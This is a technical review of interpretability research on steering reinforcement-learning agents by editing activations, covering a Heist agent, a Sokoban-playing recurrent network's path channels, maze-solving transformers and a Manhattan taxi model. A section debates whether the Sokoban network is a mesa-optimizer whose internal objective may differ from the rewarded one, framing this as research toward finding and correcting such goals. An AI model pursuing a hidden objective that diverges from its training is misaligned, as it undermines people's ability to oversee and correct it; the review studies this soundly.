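A third experiment edited single activations, as Mini and colleagues did in the maze. In a forked maze with all four objects, the author set one position in one channel to a chosen value and recorded which object the agent went for. Different ranges of values in the same channel corresponded to different objects. Most of the successful values were well beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations, so the author treats this experiment as a test of what the weights can respond to rather than how the network normally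 picks a target.

The maze network, by contrast, has cheese channels, and the author suggests that agents with several goals may encode them differently from agents with one. But the two networks also differ in other ways. The Heist network has a third as many convolutional layers and, in its later ones, far fewer channels (32, against 128 in the layer Mini and colleagues edited), which makes it more likely to use one channel for several purposes. It also trained on unlimited levels instead of 100,000. Training the five-layer network on the ordinary maze game would show whether it develops cheese channels.

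### Regions still to visit

The author then tracked the channels over whole games instead of single images. In the six channels that varied most, the average activation rose sharply each time the agent collected something. Channel 18 of conv4a, for example, averaged −12.6 at the start of a game and about −0.8 at the end.

Plotting the channel as a map showed where the rise came from. Strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go, following the shape of the corridors. When the agent collected an object, the activations around it rose from strongly negative to nearly zero. The author calls this *spatial gating*.

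The author gives two conflicting explanations of the pattern. One is that the negative values suppress objects that the agent should leave for later, and the suppression lifts as the game proceeds. The other is that they mark regions as worth visiting. Removing the values should make the agent more likely to go to a region if they were suppressing it, but should make the agent stay away if they were marking it as worth visiting.

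The author tested this in the cross maze by setting the activations in three of the four arms to zero. The maze stayed the same, so the agent could still walk anywhere. The agent went to the green key in the unedited arm instead of the blue key. The author reports that the edit redirected the agent in 100% of tests, which favours the second explanation.

The author then shuffled the objects between the arms. The agent still avoided the edited arms, so the edit acts on places rather than particular objects. To find out which channels matter, the author started with all 32 and removed them from the edit one by one for as long as it kept working. Editing thirteen channels was enough to keep the agent out of any edited arm every time, but leaving out one more could lower the success rate by up to 25%. Removing the channels in a different order might have left a different sufficient set.

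These channels are often zero, whereas the single-position experiment used very high activations, so the author considers this the better causal evidence. The test still doesn't establish what the edit removes, because setting an arm to zero erases everything the layer holds about that arm, including any sign that it contains an object. The agent may have had only one object left to see, much as subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese from the maze agent.

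It is also unclear whether the edit's effect comes from changing the negative values. A ReLU directly after the layer would turn both −12.6 and 0 into 0, so the edit would matter only because it erased the positive activations in the same region. Setting only the negative activations to zero in one test, and only the positive ones in another, would settle this.

The 100% is not directly comparable to the scores of the maze edits. In the cross maze, the agent makes one choice among four short arms, while Mini and colleagues scored every step on the way to every open square. The Heist edit also sets the destination indirectly. It closes off the places where the agent should not go, and the agent then chooses among the rest according to its trained preferences.

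### One number added to a whole layer

If the activation level tells the network which object is next, changing the level everywhere should change the target. The author tested this by adding a single number, the *offset*, to every activation in every channel of a layer. This worked much better than steering vectors for or against a particular object, which the author had also tried. The results from the cross maze are:

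| Layer | Offset | Object | Share of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | gem | 12.2% |

The edit clearly worked for the green key, replacing one near-certain choice with another. The red key was harder to select in conv4a, which the author suggests is because training always put it last among the keys. The gem was harder still. Its best rate was 3% in conv4a and 12% in conv2a, but 50% in conv1a, the first layer. At extreme offsets, the agent more often collected nothing, although it could mostly still navigate.

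An offset can have this much effect even though it treats all positions alike. Take the filter equation from earlier and add c to every input:

y′[t] = Σ_j f[j] · (x[t − j] + c) = y[t] + c · Σ_j f[j]

Adding a constant c to the whole board shifts every output away from the edges by c times the sum of the filter's weights, so a filter whose weights sum to zero is unaffected there. The filter for isolated objects in the 4×4 example has a 2 in the centre and four −1s, which sum to −2. Adding 4.8 to the board would lower its outputs by 9.6, and a ReLU would then set them all to zero. Subtracting 5.8 would raise them by 11.6, and every square would pass the ReLU. An offset can therefore switch whole channels in the next layer off or on.

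The author explains the switch to the green key through spatial gating. The activations are strongly negative early in a game and rise as the agent collects objects. Adding a positive number makes them resemble activations from a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next.

This predicts that increasing the offset should lead the agent through the game's order, from blue to green to red to the gem. In conv4a, the red key instead needed a negative offset, which should have made the game look earlier. The author is unsure why and suggests some kind of wraparound effect. In conv2a, a positive offset selected the red key, so the same sign can have different effects in different layers. The author concedes that it is hard to know in advance which value will select which object, so in practice one has to try many values and see what the agent does.

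There may be a simpler explanation for the conv4a results that doesn't involve the stage of the game. Suppose each kind of object produces its own level, with blue at −4, green at −8.8 and red at 1.8, and the later layers steer the agent toward the object whose level is closest to −4. With no edit, the agent would go to the blue key. Adding 4.8 would raise green to −4, and subtracting 5.8 would lower red to −4. These levels are invented to fit the results, but the actual levels can be measured directly in the T-shaped maze, which would test the idea. If it is right, green should be below blue and red above it in the channels that matter.

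### Where to go and what to fetch

The two edits seem to act on different variables. Setting a region to zero changes the map, and the agent avoids that region whichever object is in it. An offset keeps the map's shape, because adding the same number to every activation preserves the differences between them. It can favour one place over another only through the edges or through later layers that treat places differently. On this account, a map-aligned code represents where to go, and which object to fetch depends on the level of the activations.

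The evidence for the first half is good, at least in the cross maze. The second half is less secure, partly because the average activation of a channel mixes the two variables. Suppose a channel has 64 positions, and 32 of them mark regions still to visit with −20, while the rest are at 0. The average is −10. If the agent collects an object and half the marks disappear, the average rises to −5:

| | Marked positions | Other positions | Average |
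| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 32 at −20 | 32 at 0 | −10 |
| After collecting an object | 16 at −20 | 48 at 0 | −5 |
| Before, with an offset of +5 | 32 at −15 | 32 at +5 | −5 |

The rise in the average came entirely from the map. The offset in the last row produces the same average, but with a quite different pattern that no stage of the game would produce. It imitates a later stage only in the average, so the agent's response to it doesn't show that the network normally uses the average. The author accepts a version of this point, noting that the offsets may work through a different pathway from the one the network uses to choose its targets.

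A second worry is that an offset might push the agent in a direction instead of towards an object. The last convolutional layer feeds dense layers, so a constant shift there can raise the probability of "up" as easily as it can change the target. The author describes randomising the objects' positions within each arm for the offset experiments. If each object also stayed in the same arm throughout, an offset that only made the agent go up would appear to select whichever object was at the top. Shuffling the objects between arms, as in the zeroing test, would rule this out.

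A stronger test of both variables would use activations that the network computed itself. One could record a layer's activations in a maze where the agent has already collected the blue key, insert them into the same maze with the blue key still there, and see whether the agent goes for the green key. Combining the two original edits would also help. If level and map are separate, an offset of +4.8 together with zeros in the green key's arm should leave the agent with a target but no reason to approach it.

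### From objects to moves

The author also trained linear probes on the layers to predict which object the agent should fetch next and which direction it should move in. Each prediction has four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

| Layer | Next object | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| conv1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| conv2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| conv3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| conv4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
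| First dense layer | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Second dense layer | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Third dense layer | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The author thinks the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers then turn it into a move. The figures for the next object support this, since they are nearly perfect in the middle of the network and fall in the dense layers. The figures for direction support it only weakly, because they are almost as high in conv3a as in the second dense layer. Much of the information about direction is therefore present before the dense layers.

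The figures at the two ends of the table are hard to believe. In conv1a, the author found five single channels that detect blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five that do the same for red keys, and three for the gem. A linear classifier with access to such signals should do far better than 20%. It could score a blue key 3, a green key 2, a red key 1 and the gem 0.5, and choose the highest-scoring object present. The author explains the low accuracy by saying that the first layer holds the signals separately and later layers combine them, but a linear probe can combine separate signals itself. It seems more likely that the probe trained badly on such a large layer. The result for the third dense layer is just as odd if that layer produces the action probabilities, because the direction of the next move should then be easy to read from it.

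The author also uses the two stages to explain why edits to the convolutional layers work. These edits change the target before the network has turned it into a direction, while earlier edits would disturb the network's representation of the board. The offset results fit this explanation only partly, because the first layer gave by far the best control over the gem. The author suggests that an edit this early bypasses the learned order. The offset may also have overwhelmed the channels that detect keys. The level would then have looked to the agent much like one with only a gem, where it had learned to go straight to the gem.

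## How Sokoban plans are built and stored in single channels

A linear probe can show that the DRC, the network that plays Sokoban, holds information about its future moves. It can't show how the network arranges that information, because the probe can combine every number the network holds for a square. In *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of their path-channels paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the 96 channels of the network's memory one by one. They found that many hold a readable piece of the plan, and they call these *path channels*. In a channel for downward box pushes, for example, a strong activation on a square means that a box on that square will later move down. A plan to push a box down a corridor and then right appears as a line of strong activations in a "down" channel, followed by a line in a "right" channel.

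### What the 96 channels hold

| Group | Channels | Meaning of a strong activation on a square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave the square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave the square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more of these directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent is here and will move in the channel's direction next |
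| Pooled next action | 4 | The same next move, copied to every square |
| Entity | 8 | A target, or in some channels a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The 59 path channels represent box movement, agent movement or combined paths. The other 37 represent the next action, the objects on the board, or something the team could not identify.

Channel 17 of the second layer marks downward box pushes with negative activations on the squares where a push will happen. The sign is arbitrary because the weights applied to a channel can also be positive or negative. It still matters when editing the plan, since a large positive value in channel 17 would erase a planned push instead of adding one.

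The regression that measured the channels' shifts is also a check on their labels. When the team removed the future moves and kept only the current contents of each square, its correlation with the box-movement channels fell from 0.66 to 0.21, while its correlation with the entity channels fell only from 0.77 to 0.71. The box-movement channels therefore contain much more than the current board state, and future moves account for a good part of the rest.

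Many directions have both short-term and long-term channels because a square can be part of the plan twice. Suppose the agent will push one box rightward through a square and later push another downward through it. The short-term "right" channel marks the first push and a long-term "down" channel marks the second. The short-term channels predict box moves over the next ten steps with an AUC above 95%. AUC is the chance that the channel is stronger on a random square where the move will happen than on one where it won't. The long-term channels predict later moves, up to about 50 steps ahead.

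The handover uses the gates of the ConvLSTM. For one channel at one square, the new hidden state h, which is the part of the memory that the path channels belong to, is

h = o × tanh(f × c + i × j)

where c is the old value of a second memory called the cell state, and o, f, i and j are gates computed from the picture and the surrounding activations. The gates f and j always lie between 0 and 1. While the "right" mark is on the square, it pushes j in the short-term "down" channel towards 0, so the product i × j almost vanishes and the later push can't enter. Once the first box has passed, the "right" mark disappears, j rises, and the "down" mark moves across from the long-term channel.

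The network depends less on its cell state than on h. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every move reduced performance by 21%, while doing the same to h left the network unable to solve any level. Edits to the plan therefore have to be made in h.

### Wiping part of the memory

To find out which channels carry information from one move to the next, the team reset one group of channels at a time. They ran the network on the previous picture with a blank memory and wrote the resulting activations into that group. Those channels then held only what the network can compute from one picture in one move.

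Wiping all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, and wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To control for group size, the team also wiped a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The unedited network solves 76.6% of these levels. If the drops are relative to that figure, as the team's description suggests, the network still solved about 32% of levels after the first wipe, 69% after the second and 45% after the third.

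Wiping path channels does about four times as much damage as wiping the same number of other channels. That is good evidence that the DRC keeps most of its lasting information in path channels. But wiping a channel erases everything it held, so the test can't show that the lost information was only the plan. Some of the 37 other channels evidently matter too. The team found that the unlabelled channels seem to come into use on harder levels and calls them heuristics, but can't say what they compute.

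### A simpler network that fills in dead ends

Small filters can find a route if the network applies them again and again, and a maze solver shows this more simply than Sokoban. The network is recurrent and convolutional like the DRC, but it learned from correct answers instead of rewards. It receives a picture of a maze with a start and an end, and has to paint the path between them white and everything else black. It trained on 9×9 mazes. Pictures of its output over 40 passes on a 33×33 maze suggest this procedure:

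1. The network marks the start and the end as positive, and dead ends, which are open squares with walls on three sides, as negative.
2. Each pass spreads these marks further along the corridors.
3. A junction waits until all but one of its branches have filled. It turns positive if any of them is positive, and negative otherwise.

The squares that end up positive form the path. This method is called dead-end filling, and it works because in a maze without loops every branch off the route leads to a dead end. The evidence is an interpretation of pictures from one maze, with no edits to test it.

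The DRC also spreads marks from square to square and uses negative marks to remove routes that lead nowhere. But a Sokoban board usually offers several routes, so the network has to choose one. It also has to record which way each push goes.

### One box on a small board

In this example, the playing area is 5×5 squares, surrounded by walls. The agent starts in row 1, column 1, the box is in row 2, column 2, and the target is in row 4, column 4. The box needs two pushes down and two to the right. The run below is idealised and has one "down" channel and one "right" channel. The real network spreads the work over three layers with several channels per direction, and the steps overlap.

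Filters in the encoder detect the box and the target. They mark the box's square, (2, 2), in both the "down" and the "right" channel. They also mark the two squares from which a single push would put a box on the target, (3, 4) in the "down" channel and (4, 3) in the "right" channel. The plan therefore starts growing from both the box and the target. In the DRC, these filters combined with those of the gates cover 9×9 squares, so they can mark several squares at once.

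*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen each piece. (A kernel is one filter connecting one channel to another.) A "down" mark on (2, 2) produces one on (3, 2), because that is where the box would arrive. Working backwards from the target, a "right" mark on (4, 3) produces one on (4, 2), because a box pushed right from there would arrive at (4, 3). The other route grows in the same way, and after one extension both are complete:

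| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | agent | | | | |
| 2 | | box, ↓ and → | → | ↓ | |
| 3 | | ↓ | | ↓ | |
| 4 | | → | → | target | |
| 5 | | | | | |

Without other input, the kernels would extend the "down" line on the left to (4, 2) and (5, 2), and the "right" line at the bottom across the target. The encoder and the entity channels prevent this by adding negative activity at targets, at walls and next to boxes. A push down from (5, 2) would drive the box into the wall, so the "down" mark on that square turns negative. The kernels that lengthen a line also carry negative values back along it, so the "down" mark on (4, 2) shrinks and the "right" mark on the same square remains.

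The box's own square still has two marks, and the box can't go both ways. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on each square, a mechanism the team calls *winner-takes-all*. As a toy version, let each mark's next value be 1.5 times its own value minus the other's value, cut off at 0 and 1:

| Pass | "Down" | "Right" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
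| 2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

A lead of 0.05 is enough to decide the competition between two channels. The team traced one level with two equally good routes, where "down" won because the trained weights happen to favour it slightly over "right". When they set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active, as expected from this explanation. The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so a push planned for later can stay stored at a square that another box crosses first.

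Once the box's route is planned, the network still has to plan the agent's. The kernels copy each "down" push into an agent channel one square higher, where the agent will have to stand. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which fill in the walk between pushes. On this board, the agent goes right to (1, 2) and pushes the box down twice, which leaves the agent on (3, 2). It then steps left to (3, 1) and down to (4, 1), and pushes the box right twice.

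At each step the agent needs only the first of these seven moves. The four grid next-action channels extract it by combining the plan with signals for the agent's position, so that only the mark on the agent's square remains. They do this partly by subtracting box movements from agent movements. Max-pooling then copies the result over the whole board into the pooled channels, which feed the dense layer. After the move, the encoder's response to the agent's new position in the picture has the opposite sign to the plan, which erases the step just taken.

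### Filters that encode the effect of a push

A planning program usually contains a *transition model*, which gives the state that follows from each state and action. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the extension kernels serve as one. Write D[r, c] for the "down" mark on row r, column c, and R[r, c] for the "right" mark. If one ignores the other two directions and the gates, extension adds the following to D[r, c]:

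w × (D[r − 1, c] + D[r + 1, c]) + u × (R[r, c − 1] + R[r + 1, c])

The term D[r − 1, c] covers a box that arrives from above and keeps moving down, and D[r + 1, c] covers a later downward push, traced back by one square. The R terms handle turns: R[r, c − 1] is for a box that arrives from the left and then goes down, and R[r + 1, c] is for one that goes down and then turns right. The positions of these weights match the rules of the game, since a downward push moves a box one row and keeps it in the same column. In the DRC, w is larger than u, so plans run straight until something blocks them, then turn.

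The kernels represent part of a transition model, as Taufeeque and colleagues say in the abstract of the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In Sokoban, a push succeeds only if the next square is free and the agent can get behind the box, and it produces a new board arrangement. The kernels encode how one box moves, and the negative signals at obstacles supply some of the remaining information. The network does not represent the whole board as it would look after the planned pushes.

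The clean pattern of weights is also an average over many kernels. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the individual kernels between "down" channels, most did not show the pattern. Their combined effect may still match the formula, as the behaviour on test levels suggests, but inspecting a single kernel would often not reveal the algorithm.

The nine convolutions in a row per move could extend a plan by up to nine squares, but in practice plans grow more slowly. On a 20×20 level, they reached seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four moves. The team thinks the need to extend plans quickly is one reason the network has so many channels for the same direction, since copies in different layers can each advance the plan by a square within one tick.

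### When a route hits a wall

The 20×20 level was built to make the network backtrack. The plan grows backwards from the target until it reaches a fork, where it can continue straight or turn. It continues straight because the straight kernels are stronger, then turns at a wall and ends at a second one. The activation at that second wall becomes strongly negative. Over the next few passes, the negative value travels back along the failed route and weakens the "down" mark at the fork. The "right" mark there can then become the stronger of the two, and the new route connects with the part of the plan growing from the box.

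To test this, the team replaced the negative activations around the second wall with their absolute values. The network then kept the failed route and planned a push straight through the wall. The team also searched 512 levels for cases where a plan's mark lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square had gone negative. Forcing the neighbour to be positive kept the mark from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The team thinks the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels have other jobs too, including handling competition between directions and avoiding pushes that would make the level unsolvable. It has not tested this explanation by filtering those cases out.

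Forcing a neighbour positive also changes two things at once. The kernels spread positive values as well as negative ones, so the edit removes the suspected cause and adds support for the plan. Setting the neighbour to zero would remove only the negative signal. If the mark still survived in most of the cases, the evidence for pruning would be stronger.

In another test, the team started the network with two unfinished routes already written into its memory, both leading from the same box to the same target. One was 13 squares long and the other seven. When each lacked its last two squares, the network completed both and chose the longer one, whose marks were stronger when they reached the target. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

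So the network picked whichever plan connected first or most strongly, without comparing their lengths. This usually still favours short routes, because plans grow one square at a time and shorter ones finish sooner. The evidence comes from a single level, but it is the closest the study comes to writing in a plan by hand, and the network continued from that plan as if it had produced it itself.

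### Boards larger than the training boards

With the small action probe in place of its dense layer, the DRC can run on boards of any size, but it fails on some simple large ones. On a zig-zag level that can grow indefinitely, it succeeds only up to 15×15. It solves the backtracking level at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40. It fails because the marks in its channels fade as the plan gets longer. On the largest board, the plan can't extend past 10 to 15 squares, and training on 10×10 boards never required longer plans.

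Based on this diagnosis, the team multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, and the network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the backtracking level up to 40×40. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop that the network couldn't prune, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step.

A simplified calculation shows how narrow the useful range of scaling can be. Suppose each extension multiplies a mark's strength by 0.8, so that 3.5% of it remains after 15 squares. Scaling by 1.2 raises the factor to 0.96, which leaves 54%. Scaling by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so every mark grows as it travels, including marks on bad routes, and a negative signal from a wall may no longer be enough to remove them. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real network has many interacting channels and saturates at high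 values.

The repair changes weights, so it isn't retargeting, but it supports the account of plan extension because the team derived it from that account. It also answers a question a reader asked the team on LessWrong in 2024 about what would happen if someone lengthened a hallway in a level, which adds steps to the solution without changing the strategy. A planner that could treat "keep going to the next junction" as one step would be barely affected. The DRC stores its plan square by square, so distance alone can make it fail.

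### Edits that change the next move

To test the labels on the network's behaviour, the team took 10,000 moves and changed the activations so that, according to the labels, the agent should do something else. An edit counted as a success if it could make the agent take any of the alternative actions. For comparison, the last two rows give results from the team's 2024 paper, where it edited activations along the directions of two linear probes, one for box moves and one for agent moves:

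| Activations edited | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe from the 2024 paper | 82.5% |
| Agent probe from the 2024 paper | 20.7% |

The channels with near-perfect scores are those the dense layer reads almost directly, so writing "left" into a pooled channel is close to choosing the action by hand. This confirms the channel's label and fully controls the next move, but the plan upstream still leads to the same place. To send the agent somewhere this way, the researcher would have to work out the route and write a new direction at every step, and the network would only carry it out.

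The 86.3% score for box channels is better evidence about the plan, because those channels lie further from the output and the network has to turn the change into a move. The score for agent channels is low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the team did not restrict the test to those moments.

The team concludes that editing channels works better than editing along the direction of a probe. The difference is large for the agent's moves. For the boxes, the comparison doesn't establish much of an advantage. Channel editing scores 86.3% and probe editing 82.5%, each with a margin of error of more than two points, and the probe was tested on hard levels while the channels were probably tested on medium ones.

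Counting an edit as successful when it produces any alternative action also overstates how reliably it produces a particular move. With the box probe, Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that only 49.3% of edits produced the specific direction they aimed for, while 82.5% produced one of the three alternatives. The channel scores count any alternative action as a success.

These scores are not comparable to the path scores from the maze, which measured whether the mouse would follow a whole route to a chosen square. A similar test for Sokoban would be to write the last few pushes towards a different target into the box channels, stop editing, and check whether the network completes that plan or reverts to its own. The test with two unfinished routes was close to this, but both routes led to the same target.

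The DRC's entity channels are its nearest equivalent to the cheese channels, because most entity channels mark targets. If the account of planning is right, writing a fake target into these channels should make plans stop at the wrong square and might also draw plans toward it. The real targets would still influence plans, because the encoder feeds them into every layer at every tick. The published scores don't include edits to the entity channels.

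### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

In a 2024 web post, Taufeeque and colleagues described the DRC as a *mesa-optimizer*, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues an objective through internal reasoning. Training doesn't specify this objective directly, so it may differ from the one that was rewarded. Researchers could practise finding such objectives in a small network that worked this way.

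Readers disagreed about whether to call the network a mesa-optimizer. One asked for evidence that it used extra thinking time to search, which Hubinger's definition requires. It might only compute more complicated features of the picture, as a deeper network without recurrence would. Another doubted that the agent would behave as a utility maximizer, whose choices all serve one consistent measure of value. A third had long considered this network one of the best examples of a mesa-optimizer and was glad to have a public copy.

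In their 2024 paper, the team concluded with low confidence that the DRC does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. A probe had failed to find a value for each plan, and they had seen no sign that the network held several plans at once.

The path channels provide much of what was missing. Two candidate routes can be active in the same tick, obstacles eliminate some routes, and competition leaves one. On that basis, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind exist, and they call the path-channel activations the network's learned value function.

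The case that the DRC searches is good, but the analysis hasn't shown it searching through whole solutions. The network compares routes for each box separately. Sokoban is hard because boxes get in each other's way, so the order of the pushes matters, and the analysis doesn't explain how the network settles that order. The network sometimes saves steps by moving one box part of the way, then another, then returning to the first, but the team can't say how or when it switches. They also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan wins for no visible reason.

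Calling the activations a "value function" is a bigger stretch. The term usually means a forecast of future reward, and Sokoban deducts 0.1 points for every step. The two-route test showed that the path channels don't register that penalty, and small differences between trained weights can break a tie. The activations measure how well part of a plan has held up against obstacles and rival directions, which helps the network choose but doesn't estimate reward. The DRC does estimate future reward at its output, and the team guesses that it does so by counting the active squares in the path channels. In their ICLR talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues are more careful. They still present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but with only "sort of a value function". The published abstract uses neither term and describes a "planning-like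 algorithm".

The analysis covers one trained network. The researchers are fairly confident that other DRCs of the same size learn the same algorithm on Sokoban, because networks trained by different groups perform alike and gain similarly from thinking time, but they say they can't prove it. They don't predict this for other designs, such as transformers, or for other games.

They hope that if language-model agents turn out to search internally, similar work could find their goals and correct them. The DRC is a poor model for correcting goals. Its filters start plans at boxes and targets and stop them at targets, so the aim of getting boxes onto targets is spread through the weights. The maze solver that fills dead ends has the same limitation. It can connect any two marked squares, but no change to its activations could make it do anything else. Editing the DRC's activations can change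 which way a box goes, and perhaps which target it goes to, but as far as the analysis shows, no activation represents the aim itself.

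## Editing goals that are not places

When a researcher edits the maze agent's goal by hand, the row and column of the edited activation specify the new destination. Many goals have no row or column, so editing them requires another way to specify the goal, which may be hard to find or may not exist.

### What would replace the row and column

| Kind of goal | Example | What replaces the position | What an editor must find first |
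| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An object, wherever it is | Fetch the gem instead of the cheese | The identity of the object | Whatever makes one kind of object attract the agent |
| An arrangement | Put every box on a target | A pattern among several objects | Activations that respond to the whole pattern and that the planning uses |
| A property over time | Collect exactly three keys | A running record | The place where the network stores the record |
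| A goal with no board | Answer honestly | A direction in activation space | Examples that differ in the goal and in little else |

A *direction in activation space* is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across a layer's activations. A steering vector is one example.

A peak in channel 55 changes where the mouse acts as if the cheese is, but it can't make the mouse pursue something other than cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Editing this agent to pursue lines of any colour could fail, because every line in its training was yellow. The network may therefore have a single feature for colour and shape, with no separate line feature to strengthen. The Heist agent did learn several objects, but finding the offset that switched it from one to another took trial and error.

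Goals that specify an arrangement are harder to edit in. Suppose the four boxes in Sokoban had to form an unbroken line anywhere on the 8×8 playing area. There are 8 × 5 = 40 horizontal placements and 40 vertical ones. A map can represent any one of them as four peaks, but it can't represent "any of the 80", because marking them all would mark every square. An editor would need an activation that measures whether the boxes line up and a planning process that uses it. Training on ordinary Sokoban doesn't reward a network for learning either.

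Some goals over time, such as "never enter this region", are close to being places, and the Heist agent did keep out of the arms that the researcher had set to zero. A goal that depends on the past needs memory. The maze network has no memory, so it gives the same probabilities whenever it sees the same picture. No fixed edit can make the mouse visit the left corner and then go for the cheese, because the picture doesn't show whether the mouse has already been there. A researcher could switch from one edit to another halfway through, but then the researcher would be the one keeping track of whether the mouse had visited the corner.

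### One rule for every square

The maze edit is a single rule that covers the whole board:

a[p] ← 5.5

Here a is channel 55 and p is any of its 256 positions. Once a researcher has seen the channel respond to cheese in a few places, the rule gives an edit to try for every other place, though many of these edits fail.

Goals that no array lists by position need a different kind of edit:

h ← h + α · u_g, where u_g = (mean of h over examples with goal g) − (mean of h over examples without it)

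In this formula, h is a layer's activations and α sets the strength. Each goal g needs its own u_g, and therefore its own examples. The subtraction gives a vector even when the network doesn't represent g. For example, suppose a network was trained only on lists of turns made by taxis. Subtracting its average activations on streets without trees from those on streets with trees would give a vector, but it would probably point towards whichever neighbourhoods have more trees. Adding it might change where the network places the taxi, but couldn't make the network seek out trees, which played no part in its training.

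This argument conflates having a goal that is a place with storing places in an array, two properties that convolutional networks happen to combine. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, can have one without the other. A transformer processes a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or other symbols. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and *attention heads* copy information between the lists. The lists correspond to squares on a board only if the tokens do.

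### Mazes written as text

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on mazes written as text. The text lists the open connections between neighbouring squares in random order, then gives the start, the target and the correct path. Each square has its own token, and the network writes the path one square at a time.

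The team's best network had about 9.6 million parameters and wrote exactly the right path in 82.4% of new 6×6 mazes. Linear probes could reconstruct most of a maze's walls from the activations at a single token, the marker that opens the path. So the network represents the map with a separate direction for each wall, rather than as a spatial array. The team read these directions but did not edit them.

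The behaviour of a smaller network suggests that heading for the target and avoiding walls are separate abilities. The network was trained only on mazes without forks. In ordinary 6×6 mazes it reached the target 94.5% of the time, but only 37.5% of its routes kept to open passages, and the rest went through walls.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) made the missing edits in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations after the first layer of two transformers, each with about 19 million parameters. To find the features that represented a connection, they trained a classifier on 10,000 examples of that connection. When they set such a feature to its highest observed value, the network could write a path through a connection that the maze didn't contain. Adding connections worked better than removing them, much as the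 top-right vector worked only when added.

These results fit the argument from listed positions. A 6×6 grid has 60 pairs of neighbouring squares, and an editor who knows the feature for one pair can't work out the feature for the next from it, so the editor has to search 60 times. In one network, for example, feature 250 stood for the passage between squares (1,2) and (1,3), and the number 250 is unrelated to those coordinates.

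The edits also changed the walls but not the target, so they are closer to the substitute-observation account of the maze edits than to a change of goal. A researcher can give these networks a different target by changing it in the text.

### A taxi with a compass

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a network they call TaxiGPT. Its goal is a place, but the most useful internal form of that goal is not a place. Vafa and colleagues trained the network in 2024 on random walks through Manhattan, using the 48-layer design of the language model GPT-2 XL. It receives an origin, a destination and the turns so far, and predicts the next turn.

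The network represents 4,516 Manhattan intersections as directions, not as an array laid out like a map. Beckmann and colleagues computed each direction from examples of that intersection. To test the directions, they chose pairs of intersections that are each one move from the destination but need different moves to reach it. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's real intersection and added the one for the other. In 93.0% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the move that would be correct from the other intersection. It never chose that move without an edit, and it chose it in 8.0% of cases when the edit used random intersections.

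Unlike positions in a channel, these directions overlap. The angle between an intersection's direction and the closest other intersection's direction averages about 48 degrees, so adding one also adds about two-thirds as much along the other. This does limited harm because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar directions, so a network that confuses two of them will often still choose a legal turn.

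The edits described so far change where the taxi seems to be. For the goal, the network uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, which holds the bearing from the current intersection to the destination. They sorted training rides into 16 groups by bearing and combined the group averages μ_b into two axes:

v_cos = Σ_b cos(θ_b) μ_b  and  v_sin = Σ_b sin(θ_b) μ_b

where θ_b is the bearing of group b. To steer the taxi on a bearing θ, they removed whatever the network had in this plane and added cos(θ) v_cos + sin(θ) v_sin, suitably scaled, at every move. After 12 moves, the taxi's overall direction of travel was off by a median of 18.1 degrees. The best possible route on the street grid would have been off by 1.0 degree.

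When they removed the compass instead, the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, though at least 99.5% of the moves were still legal. Removing a random plane left the share at 94%.

The compass result weakens one part of the argument from listed positions. Sixteen groups of examples gave an edit for every bearing, including bearings between the groups, so a single rule can cover a family of goals without an array if the goals vary smoothly. No such rule is obvious for sets of goals like "gem, cheese, key" or "honest, cautious, brief".

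It also shows why a goal stored as a direction is harder to edit. The bearing has to change as the taxi moves, and it doesn't indicate when to stop. A separate feature marks arrival, and adding it made "stop" the network's top choice in 98.3% of 400 cases where the goal was far away. To send the taxi to a new intersection by editing, a researcher would have to recompute the bearing at every move and switch on the arrival feature at the end. Changing the destination in the input would be far easier.

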